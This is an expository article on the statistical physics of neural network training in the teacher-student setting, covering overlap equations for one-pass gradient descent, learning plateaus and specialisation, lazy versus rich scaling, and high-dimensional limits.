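# The statistical physics of deep linear and multi-layer networks trained on data from a teacher network

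## Teacher, student and the quantities that summarise training

The statistical physics of learning studies the training of neural networks with methods that physicists developed for systems of many interacting parts. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from averages over its molecules, without following each one. A large network has too many weights to follow individually, but its error may depend only on a few averages over them, which theorists can often calculate. The calculation requires knowing how the training data were generated, so theorists usually generate the data themselves. One network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels.

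*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) traces the approach from models of associative memory inspired by spin glasses (magnets with disordered interactions) to single neurons and then multilayer networks. In 1995, Biehl and Schwarze, and Saad and Solla, reduced the training of small two-layer networks to a closed set of differential equations. Interest revived when deep learning advanced faster in practice than in theory.

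### The setting

A network with one hidden layer takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√d), with i running from 1 to N.

Each of the N terms is the contribution of one hidden unit, or neuron, with its own weight vector wᵢ and output weight aᵢ. The unit passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed scalar function g, called the activation function. Common choices are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and smooth S-shaped functions. The factor 1/√d keeps the weighted sum of order one when the entries of wᵢ and x are of order one. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next, and L is the number of hidden layers.

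Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared loss, which is the squared difference between output and label, summed over P training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient of the loss. The learning rate η sets the step size.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use the version of the teacher-student setting that most later work shares. The entries of each input are independent standard normal numbers, the teacher has M hidden units, and the labels may carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The generalisation error e is half the squared difference between student and teacher outputs, averaged over fresh inputs. Some papers drop the half, and some compare the student with the noisy label, which adds the noise variance to every error.

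With a known teacher, zero error is attainable in principle whenever the student can copy the teacher, and comparing N with M gives a clear measure of how oversized the student is. A limitation of this setup is that Gaussian inputs have no structure of their own. Goldt and colleagues checked one of their results by replacing these inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, still labelled by a teacher network, and found that the final error depended on student size in the same way.

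Setting g(z) = z in every layer gives a deep linear network. Its weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so it computes nothing that a single layer could not. Its training is another matter, because, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, put it, the model is linear in its inputs but nonlinear in its parameters. Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let the output be abx, let the target be cx with c positive, and take the loss (ab − c)²/2. In the limit of small steps,

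da/dt = b(c − ab) and db/dt = a(c − ab).

If a = b at the start, the product p = ab obeys dp/dt = 2p(c − p). It changes slowly while it is small, then accelerates, then levels off at c. A single weight p trained on the same target can represent exactly the same functions, but it obeys dp/dt = c − p and changes fastest at the start.

### One linear unit, solved in full

The simplest student is a single linear unit with weight vector w, and its teacher is a single linear unit with weight vector u. Their outputs are w·x/√d and u·x/√d. Since the entries of x are independent with variance one, averaging a product of two such outputs over x leaves the scaled inner product of the weight vectors. Three of these occur:

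T = u·u/d, R = u·w/d, Q = w·w/d.

Expanding the square in the definition of the error gives

e = (T − 2R + Q)/2.

The error therefore depends on the 2d weights only through three numbers: R, the overlap of the student with the teacher; Q, the overlap of the student with itself; and T, which never changes. Physicists call such quantities order parameters, meaning a small set of quantities that determine the error of a large system and whose fluctuations vanish as the system grows.

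Now train the student by one-pass gradient descent, in which every step uses a fresh example. Write Δ = (w − u)·x/√d for the student's mistake on that example. The step is

w → w − (η/√d) Δ x.

Taking the inner product of both sides with u and dividing by d shows that R changes by −(η/d) Δ (u·x/√d), which averages to (η/d)(T − R). Squaring both sides shows that Q changes by

−(2η/d) Δ (w·x/√d) + (η²/d) Δ² (x·x/d).

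For large d the factor x·x/d is very nearly one, and the average change is (1/d) times 2η(R − Q) + η²(T − 2R + Q). Every change is of order 1/d, so it takes about d steps for anything visible to happen. With time t defined as the number of steps divided by d, the averages become

dR/dt = η(T − R)

dQ/dt = 2η(R − Q) + η²(T − 2R + Q).

Half the second equation minus the first is an equation for the error alone, de/dt = −η(2 − η)e, with the solution

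e(t) = e(0) exp(−η(2 − η)t).

Because each step uses one example, t also equals P/d. Learning is fastest at η = 1, where the error halves with every 0.69d examples. At η = 2 the error stops falling, and above η = 2 it grows without bound. This divergence cannot be detected from the overlap R, which converges to T for any positive η. Q diverges because of the η² term, which accounts for the length the student gains by updating on one random example at a time.

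Hara and Okada, in *Ensemble learning of linear perceptrons; Online learning theory*, solved the case η = 1 with T = Q(0) = 1 and found R = 1 − exp(−t) and e = exp(−t), in agreement with their simulations. For a general learning rate, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, explain the threshold at η = 2 geometrically. A step multiplies the student's mistake on the current example by 1 − η, so the mistake vanishes at η = 1, and at η = 2 the student lands equally far away on the other side. The decay law also follows from this. On average, 1/d of the squared distance between w and u lies along a random input direction, and the step multiplies that share by (1 − η)². Each step therefore multiplies the whole squared distance by about 1 − η(2 − η)/d, and repeating this td times gives the exponential.

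Label noise, extra linear units and trainable output weights affect how the student learns without adding to the functions it can compute. Label noise of variance σ² adds η²σ² to dQ/dt, and the error then settles at ησ²/(4 − 2η) instead of zero. If the student has N linear units with output weights fixed at one, only the sum of the weight vectors affects the output. Every unit receives the same update, so the sum moves N times as far per step, and the student behaves like a single unit with learning rate Nη. Its final error is Nησ²/(4 − 2Nη), which Goldt and colleagues derived by a longer calculation, and training diverges above η = 2/N. In their experiments, the final error no longer grew with N when gradient descent trained the output weights as well.

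### Why the fluctuations vanish

The derivation replaced the random changes in R and Q at each step with their averages, which ignores deviations of order 1/d. Because the examples are independent, these deviations partly cancel. Over d steps their variances add up to about d × 1/d² = 1/d, so the accumulated deviation is of order 1/√d, while the average changes add up to order one. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) states the general theorem that a process with a small systematic drift at each step, plus zero-mean noise whose variance per step is small enough, converges to the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

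For two-layer networks, Goldt and colleagues proved that the expected deviation from the differential equations is at most a constant over √d over any fixed interval of time t. A single training run at d = 784 already lay close to the predicted curve. Their proof assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes g(z) = z, so the linear unit needs separate theorems. *Scaling Limit* (2017) gives a deterministic limit for one-pass regularised linear regression, and *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance* (Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He, 2023) treats least squares without assuming Gaussian inputs. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) extends the differential equations to inputs with correlated entries and derives stability thresholds for the learning rate, the simplest of which is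 η = 2. At finite d, averaging one step exactly for Gaussian inputs lowers the threshold for the mean error only slightly, from 2 to 2d/(d + 2), which is 1.96 at d = 100.

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) showed that below a critical scaling of the step size, the summary quantities follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. At the critical scaling, a correction term appears. The step size above has this critical scaling, and for the linear unit the correction is the η² term.

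Fluctuations do matter where the average change is zero. A linear student that starts with R = 0 moves off at once, since dR/dt = ηT. With a quadratic activation, u and −u define the same teacher, so the averaged equations favour neither sign. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) notes that a student starting from zero weights then never acquires any overlap. Random initial weights have an overlap of order 1/√d by chance, and exponential growth from there to order one takes a time t of order log d, so the length of training depends on the size of this initial fluctuation. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, describes the random motion near such stationary points. In some problems the motion pulls back towards the point, and in others it can push away from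 it, depending on step size and noise.

### Four ways to obtain a trained student

One-pass gradient descent is the easiest procedure to analyse because each fresh example is independent of the current weights, which is why the averages above were so simple. It is also less artificial than it once looked, because large language models see most of their training inputs only once or twice, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) point out in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*.

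Full-batch gradient flow uses all P examples at every moment. The weights soon depend on the same inputs that are used to update them, so R and Q no longer form a closed system, and the theory must include how the present state depends on the past.

Noisy gradient descent, or Langevin dynamics, adds weight decay and random kicks to the full-batch gradient. With training loss E, temperature τ and a Gaussian prior of variance s² on each weight, it reads

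dw/dt = −∇E − (τ/s²)w + √(2τ) × white noise.

Training with thermal noise, if run for long enough, visits weight vectors with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−E/τ), where E is the training loss and τ is the temperature. This distribution is called the Gibbs posterior, and theorists can use it to study the end of training without following the path that led there. They also use Gibbs distributions to study loss minimisers that have no explicit formula. *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem* (2017), for example, starts from a Gibbs distribution and takes the temperature to zero at the end of the calculation.

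In Bayes-optimal inference, the learner knows the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the noise level. It predicts with the average output under the exact posterior given the data, so it needs no training algorithm. No method can achieve a lower average squared error on the same data.

The linear unit shows how much these can differ. Assume that the labels are noiseless and P is smaller than d. The teacher weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which is also the prior, and both gradient methods start from zero weights.

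| Procedure | Generalisation error | At P = d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient descent, η = 1 | exp(−P/d)/2 | 0.30 |
| Full-batch gradient flow, run to the end | (1 − P/d)/2 | 0.25 |
| One draw from the Gibbs posterior, temperature → 0 | 1 − P/d | 0.50 |
| Bayes-optimal prediction | (1 − P/d)/2 | 0.25 |

Gradient flow moves w only within the space spanned by the P training inputs, which contains a fraction P/d of the teacher's squared length. Gradient flow recovers this part perfectly and leaves the rest at zero. A Gibbs draw fits the same part but fills the remaining directions with random values from the prior, which doubles the error. Averaging over many draws cancels those random values and gives the Bayes-optimal result. Gradient flow matches this result only because of the particular model and starting point. From random initial weights of unit variance, it would do only as well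 as a single Gibbs draw.

One-pass and full-batch training differ more on nonlinear problems. For a single teacher direction with a quadratic activation, one-pass gradient descent needs about d log d examples to find any of the signal. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Mondelli, 2026) shows that full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, from small initial weights, recovers the teacher exactly with a number of examples proportional to d. With the same activation but a different loss, full-batch training also needs the extra factor of log d in the number of examples.

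A successful algorithm also need not resemble a Gibbs sampler. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) discusses a teacher and student whose weights are all +1 or −1. Below about 1.245 examples per weight, exponentially many students fit the labels. At least four known algorithms find a student that fits, except in a window around that value. The paper concludes that these algorithms cannot be sampling the equilibrium distribution and that their dynamics favour some solutions over others. Huang and Deng note that the noise in ordinary mini-batch training varies in strength with direction and depends on the weights and the data, so it need not lead to a Gibbs distribution.

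A theory of one procedure therefore may not apply to another. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculate Bayes-optimal errors for multilayer networks. They state that their theory is static and does not describe how learning happens during training.

### Lazy and rich training

For a network with a few hidden units, a constant factor in front of the output matters little. As N grows, that factor decides whether the hidden units change at all. Write the network as

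f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) Σᵢ aᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√d)

with output weights of order one, and use a learning rate proportional to γ². The derivative of the output with respect to one unit's weighted sum is of order 1/(γ√N). Multiplying by the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes each weighted sum by about γ/√N. The N changes act together on the output, which moves by N × (γ/√N) × 1/(γ√N), that is, by an amount of order one whatever γ is. The choice of γ controls only how much the hidden features move in the process.

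Standard parameterisation, in the physicists' sense, sets γ = 1, so the output has a factor of 1/√N. Each hidden feature then changes by about 1/√N, which vanishes at infinite width. This is called lazy training, and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. Mean-field parameterisation sets γ proportional to √N, which gives the output a factor of 1/N. Features then change by an amount of order one even at infinite width, which is called rich training. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the two as ends of one scale, with γ = N^r and r between 0 and 1/2. At finite width, behaviour varies smoothly along the scale, but at infinite width every r below 1/2 is lazy.

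Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference. A student with 200 ReLU units trains on two-dimensional inputs labelled by a teacher with three units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weight vectors hardly move.

Machine-learning papers usually call the rich scaling μP, for maximal update parameterisation. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), μP is equivalent to mean-field parameterisation at sufficient numerical precision. However, "mean-field" can also mean a factor 1/N in every layer after the first, which is a different scaling in deep networks. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) calls that scheme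 "integrable" to avoid the confusion, and contrasts it with μP, which keeps 1/√N in the intermediate layers and uses 1/N only at the output. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that the integrable scheme starts at a stationary point at infinite width when the network has more than four layers. Programmers use "standard parameterisation" for the default initialisation in their software. Karkada shows that this default is not on the scale from lazy to rich and becomes unstable at large width if the learning rate stays constant. With a learning rate of order 1/N, it trains lazily, as *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) notes.

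The output factor also matters for a Gibbs posterior, which has no learning rate. Barbier and colleagues compare two scalings of the output weights. With weights of order 1/√N, the infinitely wide network reduces to a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) that is fixed in advance, whereas with weights of order 1/N, the kernel depends on the data.

### Which sizes grow together

Calculations become exact only when some sizes go to infinity, and the answer depends on which sizes grow and how fast they grow relative to each other. Four such limits recur.

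| Limit | Sizes | What summarises the student | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hidden units | d → ∞, N fixed, P of order d | Finite tables of overlaps R and Q | A narrow network can represent only a limited range of functions |
| Infinite width | N → ∞, P fixed | A kernel: the NNGP kernel for random weights, the neural tangent kernel for lazy training | Under standard parameterisation the hidden features do not adapt |
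| Proportional | P, N and d → ∞ at fixed ratios, with load α = P/N | A kernel rescaled by finite width and the labels | Far fewer examples than weights, so feature learning is weak |
| Wide network, quadratic data | N proportional to d, P of order d² | Statistics of very many overlaps | Much harder to analyse |

A real network has finite sizes, so the limits in these rows can only approximate it. When d, N and P are all 1,000, the proportional limit is the natural approximation. If P rises to a million, there are as many examples as weights, as in the last row. The overlaps R and Q are still defined in that limit, but each is a table of about a million entries, so Zhou and colleagues follow the distribution of the entries instead. Barbier and colleagues consider this limit the closest of the four to current large language models, because compute-optimal training increases parameters and data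 in equal proportion.

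## Overlap equations for narrow two-layer networks

For a single linear unit, three overlaps determine the error because the error is quadratic in the weights. With a nonlinear activation function, the error is no longer quadratic, but a small table of overlaps still determines it. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla solved one-pass gradient descent for any number of hidden units in the teacher and the student, using a method that becomes exact as d grows. Riegler and Biehl extended the approach in 1995 to students whose output weights are also trained.

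### From weights to overlaps

Let the student have N hidden units with weight vectors wᵢ and the teacher M hidden units with weight vectors uₘ. For now, fix every output weight at one, which makes each network what physicists call a soft committee machine. An input x enters the two networks only through the weighted sums

λᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d and ρₘ = uₘ·x/√d,

known as pre-activations. The student's mistake on a noisy example is Δ = Σᵢ g(λᵢ) − Σₘ g(ρₘ) − σζ, where ζ is a standard normal number.

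If x is Gaussian and independent of the current weights, the N + M pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are the overlaps:

⟨λᵢλₖ⟩ = wᵢ·wₖ/d = Qᵢₖ, ⟨λᵢρₘ⟩ = wᵢ·uₘ/d = Rᵢₘ, ⟨ρₘρₙ⟩ = uₘ·uₙ/d = Tₘₙ.

The angle brackets denote an average over inputs and label noise. Covariances determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so the average of any function of the pre-activations depends only on Q, R and T.

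The rest follows the linear case. One step of gradient descent is

wᵢ → wᵢ − (η/√d) Δ g′(λᵢ) x.

Taking inner products with uₘ and with the other student vectors, averaging, and measuring time as t = P/d gives

dRᵢₘ/dt = −η⟨Δ g′(λᵢ) ρₘ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = −η⟨Δ g′(λᵢ) λₖ + Δ g′(λₖ) λᵢ⟩ + η²⟨Δ² g′(λᵢ) g′(λₖ)⟩.

The right-hand sides depend only on Q, R and T, so the system is closed. If training also updates the student's output weights, they become order parameters too, each with its own equation.

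For some activation functions the averages have closed forms. The usual choice is g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. For Gaussian variables a, b and c with covariances C,

⟨g(a) g(b)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[ C(a,b) / √((1 + C(a,a))(1 + C(b,b))) ]

⟨g′(a) b g(c)⟩ = (2/π) [C(b,c)(1 + C(a,a)) − C(a,b)C(a,c)] / [(1 + C(a,a)) √((1 + C(a,a))(1 + C(c,c)) − C(a,c)²)].

The second formula supplies every term of order η. The η² term needs an average over four variables, which is another arcsine. Expanding the square in the generalisation error and applying the first formula gives

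e = (1/π) { Σᵢₖ arcsin[Qᵢₖ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ))] + Σₘₙ arcsin[Tₘₙ/√((1 + Tₘₘ)(1 + Tₙₙ))] − 2 Σᵢₘ arcsin[Rᵢₘ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₘₘ))] }.

With one unit on each side and Q = T = 1, the first two arcsines are both arcsin(1/2) = π/6, and the error reduces to

e = 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2).

It equals 1/3 when the student is uncorrelated with the teacher, 0.17 at R = 0.5, 0.04 at R = 0.9 and zero at R = 1. While both vectors have unit norm, the overlap obeys

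dR/dt = (η/π) [ (2 − R²)/√(4 − R²) − R/√3 ].

At R = 0 this is η/π, so the student starts to align immediately. Because erf has a linear part, it distinguishes u from −u, so a single erf unit avoids the log d delay that a quadratic activation causes. Networks with two or more erf units have a different kind of delay.

### The plateau

In simulations with several hidden units, the error falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time and then falls again. Barber and colleagues, in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, describe this plateau as a phase of near-perfect symmetry between the hidden units. Each student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. The plateau ends with specialisation, when individual student units align with individual teacher units.

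The equations show where the plateau comes from. Take N = M, teacher vectors that are orthogonal with unit norm, noiseless labels and a small learning rate, so that the η² term drops out. Suppose that every Rᵢₘ has the same value R and every Qᵢₖ the same value Q. With D = √(2 + 2Q − R²), the system shrinks to

dR/dt = (2η/π(1 + Q)) [ (1 + Q − NR²)/D − NR/√(1 + 2Q) ]

dQ/dt = (4η/π(1 + Q)) [ NR/D − NQ/√(1 + 2Q) ].

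Rosenow and Kühn, in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, give the same pair with an extra factor 1/N. Setting the second equation to zero gives R/D = Q/√(1 + 2Q). Substituting that into the first gives R² = Q/N, and together the two conditions fix

Q = 1/(2N − 1) and R = 1/√(N(2N − 1)).

For N = 1 this is the perfect solution. For larger N it is a fixed point with a positive error,

e = N/6 − (N²/π) arcsin(1/(2N)),

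which is 0.012 for two units and 0.020 for three. A student with zero weights has error N/6, so two units on the plateau have already removed 96.5% of it. As N grows, the remaining fraction tends to 1 − 3/π, or 4.5%, which is exactly what the best linear approximation to the teacher leaves unexplained. The student has learned the linear part of the teacher, with all its units computing the same function. This differs from lazy training, as *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* points out, because the weights have moved a long way.

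To see why the student eventually leaves, give one student unit a slightly larger overlap with teacher unit 1 than with teacher unit 2, and call the difference s. To first order in s, the terms that would restore the symmetry cancel at the fixed point, and what remains is

ds/dt = κs, with κ = (2η/π) R/D³ = (2η/π) N/√((2N − 1)(2N + 1)³).

The rate κ is positive, so the fixed point is unstable and the asymmetry grows exponentially. For two units κ is 0.066η, so s grows by a factor of e every 15/η units of time. For many units κ is about η/(2πN), so wider networks of this kind escape the fixed point more slowly.

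If the initial asymmetry is s₀, the plateau lasts for a time of about (1/κ) log(1/s₀). With two units, doubling s₀ shortens the plateau by about 10/η, whatever s₀ was. As with the quadratic activation, the plateau from random initial weights therefore lasts for a time of order log d, and here raising d a hundredfold adds about 35/η. A network that starts exactly symmetric never escapes the plateau. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, make the same point about the average starting values at infinite d, and their runs show a slightly longer plateau at d = 10⁷ than at d = 10⁵.

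### How the input covariance changes the plateau

Plateaus were a common problem in the 1990s, but practitioners now seldom report them. Yoshida and Okada looked for an explanation in the data by allowing the inputs to have a general covariance matrix Σ. The update of wᵢ·Σwₖ then involves wᵢ·Σ²wₖ, whose update involves Σ³, and so on. The equations close because a covariance matrix with n distinct eigenvalues satisfies a polynomial equation of degree n, so n versions of each overlap are enough. The equations depend only on the eigenvalues of Σ and the initial overlaps.

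They solved the equations numerically for a student and a teacher with two erf units each and output weights fixed at one. First they gave all input directions the same variance μ. As μ decreased, the plateau became lower and longer, and its length grew faster than 1/μ, whereas learning in a linear network slows by a factor of exactly 1/μ. The growth rate above explains the difference. Recalculated for input variance μ, it is proportional to μ³ when μ is small, because small pre-activations stay on the nearly straight part of the erf curve, where two teacher units are hard to tell apart from their average. The near-linearity also makes the plateau low, because little error is left once the student has fitted the linear part.

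Yoshida and Okada then held the average eigenvalue at one and split the eigenvalues into two equal groups, one above the average and one below. Widening the split shortened the plateau. They suggest that training on MNIST, whose average input variance is only about 0.11, may involve a plateau too long and too low for anyone to notice. Their evidence comes from numerical solutions for two hidden units, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports this explanation of modern networks.

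### Students larger than their teacher

The early papers mostly gave the student as many units as the teacher. Goldt and colleagues studied what happens to the final error when the student has more. With noiseless labels and N ≥ M, the error goes to zero. With noisy labels and a fixed learning rate, the weights never stop changing, so the error stays above zero.

Their first experiments trained only the first layer, with d = 784, η = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. For erf units and small η, they derived the final error

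e = (ησ²/2π) (N − M + M/√3).

For small learning rates η, the student's final error rises linearly with the number of surplus units. With a two-unit teacher, a five-unit student ends with 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. Single training runs from random initial weights agreed closely with the full theory, from which this small-η result follows. The final overlaps show that M student units each specialise to one teacher unit, while the surplus units have nothing left to learn and pick up label noise, which increases the error.

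A short calculation gives the cost of each unit. Label noise kicks the weights of unit i along aᵢg′(λᵢ)x, and the curvature of the error around the noiseless solution is the average outer product of those same vectors. For small η, kicks and restoring force balance when every direction that affects the output has variance ησ²/2, and the error is then

e = (ησ²/4) Σᵢ aᵢ² ⟨g′(λᵢ)²⟩.

For erf units, the average squared slope is (2/π)/√(1 + 2Qᵢᵢ). A surplus unit with weights near zero operates where the curve is steepest, so it adds √3 times as much error as a unit that has matched a teacher vector of unit norm. For linear units the slope is one, which gives the error of about Nησ²/4 found in the linear case.

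The formula also suggests a remedy, since the cost depends on the squares of the output weights. In a second set of experiments, Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, with d = 500, a two-unit teacher whose output weights were both 4, and the same noise and learning rate. The final error of erf students now fell as N grew. In a student with five units, two had specialised to one teacher unit and three to the other, and the output weights within each group added up to roughly 4. The student was averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. For a single teacher unit with output weight v, they found

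e = ησ²v²/(2√3 πN),

in agreement with the formula above, because N copies with output weight v/N have squares that sum to v²/N.

| Activation | Final error as N grows, first layer trained | Final error as N grows, both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| erf | Rises linearly | Falls, as 1/N for a one-unit teacher |
| ReLU | Rises linearly (experiment) | Constant (experiment) |
| Linear | Rises, linearly at small η | Constant (experiment) |

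In ReLU students, several units shared the function of each teacher unit, whereas each unit in erf students matched a single teacher unit. The averaging solution did not form in ReLU students. Fixing their output weights at 1/N gave a lower error than training them. The resulting weights would also have been a fixed point of training both layers, but gradient descent from small random weights did not reach it.

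The first-layer result held under several controls. Mini-batches did not change it, Goldt and colleagues found no case in which weight decay helped a student with surplus units, and a learning rate of 1/N only made the error level off at large N. However, the result concerns surplus units under a constant learning rate, and the error is proportional to that rate, so lowering η towards zero would remove the penalty but require more examples.

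### When gradient noise survives

The learning rate η and the width N together determine whether this kind of noise is present. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent* lets both vary with d, for networks that average their hidden units instead of summing them. Each step then changes the overlaps by a learning term of order η/(Nd) and a noise term of order η²/(N²d), so the ratio of noise to learning is of order η/N.

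| As d grows, η/N | Examples per unit of time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tends to zero | of order dN/η | The noise term vanishes, and the error can reach zero even with noisy labels |
| stays constant | of order d | Both terms survive, and the error levels off in proportion to ησ² |
| grows, but more slowly than √d | of order d(N/η)² | Noise dominates, and the teacher overlaps keep their initial values |
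| grows faster than √d | | No theorem guarantees a differential equation |

Gradient flow, in the first row, reaches a lower error because it uses more data, so it makes sense to stay in that regime but close to the one in the second row. Simulations with eight student units, four teacher units and η proportional to 1/√d tested the prediction that the final error falls as d^(−0.5). The fitted exponents were −0.46, −0.49 and −0.50 at three noise levels. With η proportional to d^(−0.25), the match was looser, with exponents between −0.20 and −0.30.

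The theorems behind these equations have become more general. The proof by Goldt and colleagues covers only a fixed number of units. The phase-diagram paper closed several gaps in that proof, chiefly by showing that the student's weight norms stay bounded, and obtained an error bound that grows only as log N with width. Its theorem requires the right-hand sides of the equations to change smoothly with the overlaps. ReLU units violate this condition where two weight vectors become parallel, which is what happens during specialisation.

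Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) observed in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* that the bound depends on η, N and d only through η/(Nd), as long as η/N stays bounded. The equations are therefore accurate when the learning rate η is small, the input dimension d is large or the network width N is large. When η/N is also small, d disappears from the equations, so two networks with different input dimensions follow the same curve if they start with the same overlaps. Dimension then affects the curve only through the initial overlaps, which are smaller for random vectors in higher dimensions.

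Ben Arous and colleagues proved a general limit theorem for any list of summary quantities whose average changes depend only on those quantities, provided that the loss and data are regular enough. One of their examples is a two-layer network classifying four Gaussian clusters arranged so that no straight line separates the classes. This example needs 22 summary quantities. From random initial weights, the smallest network they study converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32, and this probability goes to zero as the hidden layer widens. The limiting equations are deterministic, but the solution they lead to depends on the random signs of the initial weights.

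All of these results bound the error over a fixed time, and the bounds grow exponentially in t. If a plateau lasts for a time of order log d, the exponential becomes a power of d, which can outgrow the theorem's factor of 1/√d. The theorems therefore establish the equations and the course of learning when it starts with some asymmetry, but they do not by themselves establish the full escape from random weights. The phase-diagram paper left that as an open problem for two-layer networks.

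### How much data specialisation needs

The plateau is a property of one training algorithm. A student might also fail to specialise because the data do not yet identify the teacher's units, in which case no change of learning rate would help. Equilibrium calculations, which use the Gibbs posterior instead of a training path, separate the two causes. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) presents such a calculation at high temperature. Specialisation begins at a critical number of examples, continuously with two hidden units and with a jump with three or more. After the jump, an unspecialised state remains metastable, meaning that it is locally stable but no longer the most probable.

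In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues remove the restriction to high temperature and allow general activation functions. They take d to infinity first and then make N large, with the number of examples proportional to the number of weights, dN. The student starts with the teacher's output weights and trains only the first layer. They average over random data sets with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. This method describes the posterior through three tables of overlaps: student with teacher, a student with itself, and one posterior draw with another.

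The third table includes a state that is absent from the equations for one-pass training. In the symmetric state, two draws from the posterior do not resemble each other or the teacher unit by unit. In the specialised state, they resemble both. In the intermediate state, which the paper calls memorisation, students trained on the same data resemble each other but not the teacher. Weak weight decay favours memorisation when data are scarce. Stronger weight decay restores the symmetric state, which generalises better, so the best strength of weight decay jumps when there are enough data for specialisation.

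Simulations with N = 10 and d = 500 tested the theory. Langevin dynamics started near the teacher followed the predicted specialised state. When started from random weights, it stayed in the unspecialised state past the point where the theory predicts specialisation. Full-batch gradient descent behaved similarly. With noiseless labels, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at P/(dN) = 1, or one example per weight. Gradient descent specialised only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for erf units. Below those values, its error matched that of typical memorising students.

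For erf units at d = 500, between about 5,000 and 12,500 examples are enough to identify the teacher in principle, but gradient descent from random weights fails to do so. The theory predicts the states on either side of the two thresholds for gradient descent, but not the thresholds themselves. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that the algorithm is attracted to atypical solutions, which carry little weight in the posterior. Their simulations used a single data set at each setting, so the second digit of 2.3 and 2.5 is not very reliable.

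### The teacher's geometry

Nearly all these calculations use a teacher with independent random weights. In high dimension, its weight vectors are almost orthogonal, so T is close to the identity matrix. The overlap equations hold for any T, and there is evidence that the choice of T matters a great deal. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three kinds of ReLU teacher with biases (constants added to the pre-activations). The first had weight vectors pointing in directions as different as possible, and half its output weights were negative. The second had the usual random weights. The third had all its weight vectors within a narrow cone and all its output weights equal to +1, and only the biases separated its units. They ran gradient flow on a large fixed data set and counted a run as successful if the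 loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

In almost every setting, students matched the spread-out teachers most often and the bunched teachers least often. They succeeded less often when the teacher had more units and more often when the input dimension was higher. A student's units can quickly find the direction that bunched teacher units share, but this leads to the symmetric plateau in the overlaps, and similar teacher units provide only a weak force for the student's units to separate and leave it.

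Students failed in two ways. In some, the switching points of ReLU units moved outside the range of the data, so those units became constant or linear on it. Others reached a local minimum with every unit still active. The first failure was less common, and the second more common, among students of spread-out teachers. Training the output layer faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher, but replacing gradient flow with Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, did not.

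These networks had between 2 and 16 inputs, so the experiment does not test the large-d equations. It does show that success rates measured with a random teacher need not carry over to teachers whose units resemble one another. Sandbrink and colleagues also found that a larger initial overlap with the teacher made success more likely but predicted the genuine local minima no better than chance, so initial overlaps alone do not fully explain the outcomes.

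### Fresh examples, Gaussian inputs, few units

The derivation used fresh examples so that x was independent of the weights. If the student instead trains on the same x twice, the first step adds −(η/√d)Δg′(λᵢ)x to wᵢ. This shifts the pre-activation at the second visit by −ηΔg′(λᵢ)(x·x/d), which is of order one however large d is. The shift is a nonlinear function of the earlier pre-activations, so the new ones are no longer Gaussian. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) treats training sets of size proportional to d, where the particular examples act like the frozen disorder in a spin glass. *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets* (Xiong and Saad) extends that approach to multilayer networks.

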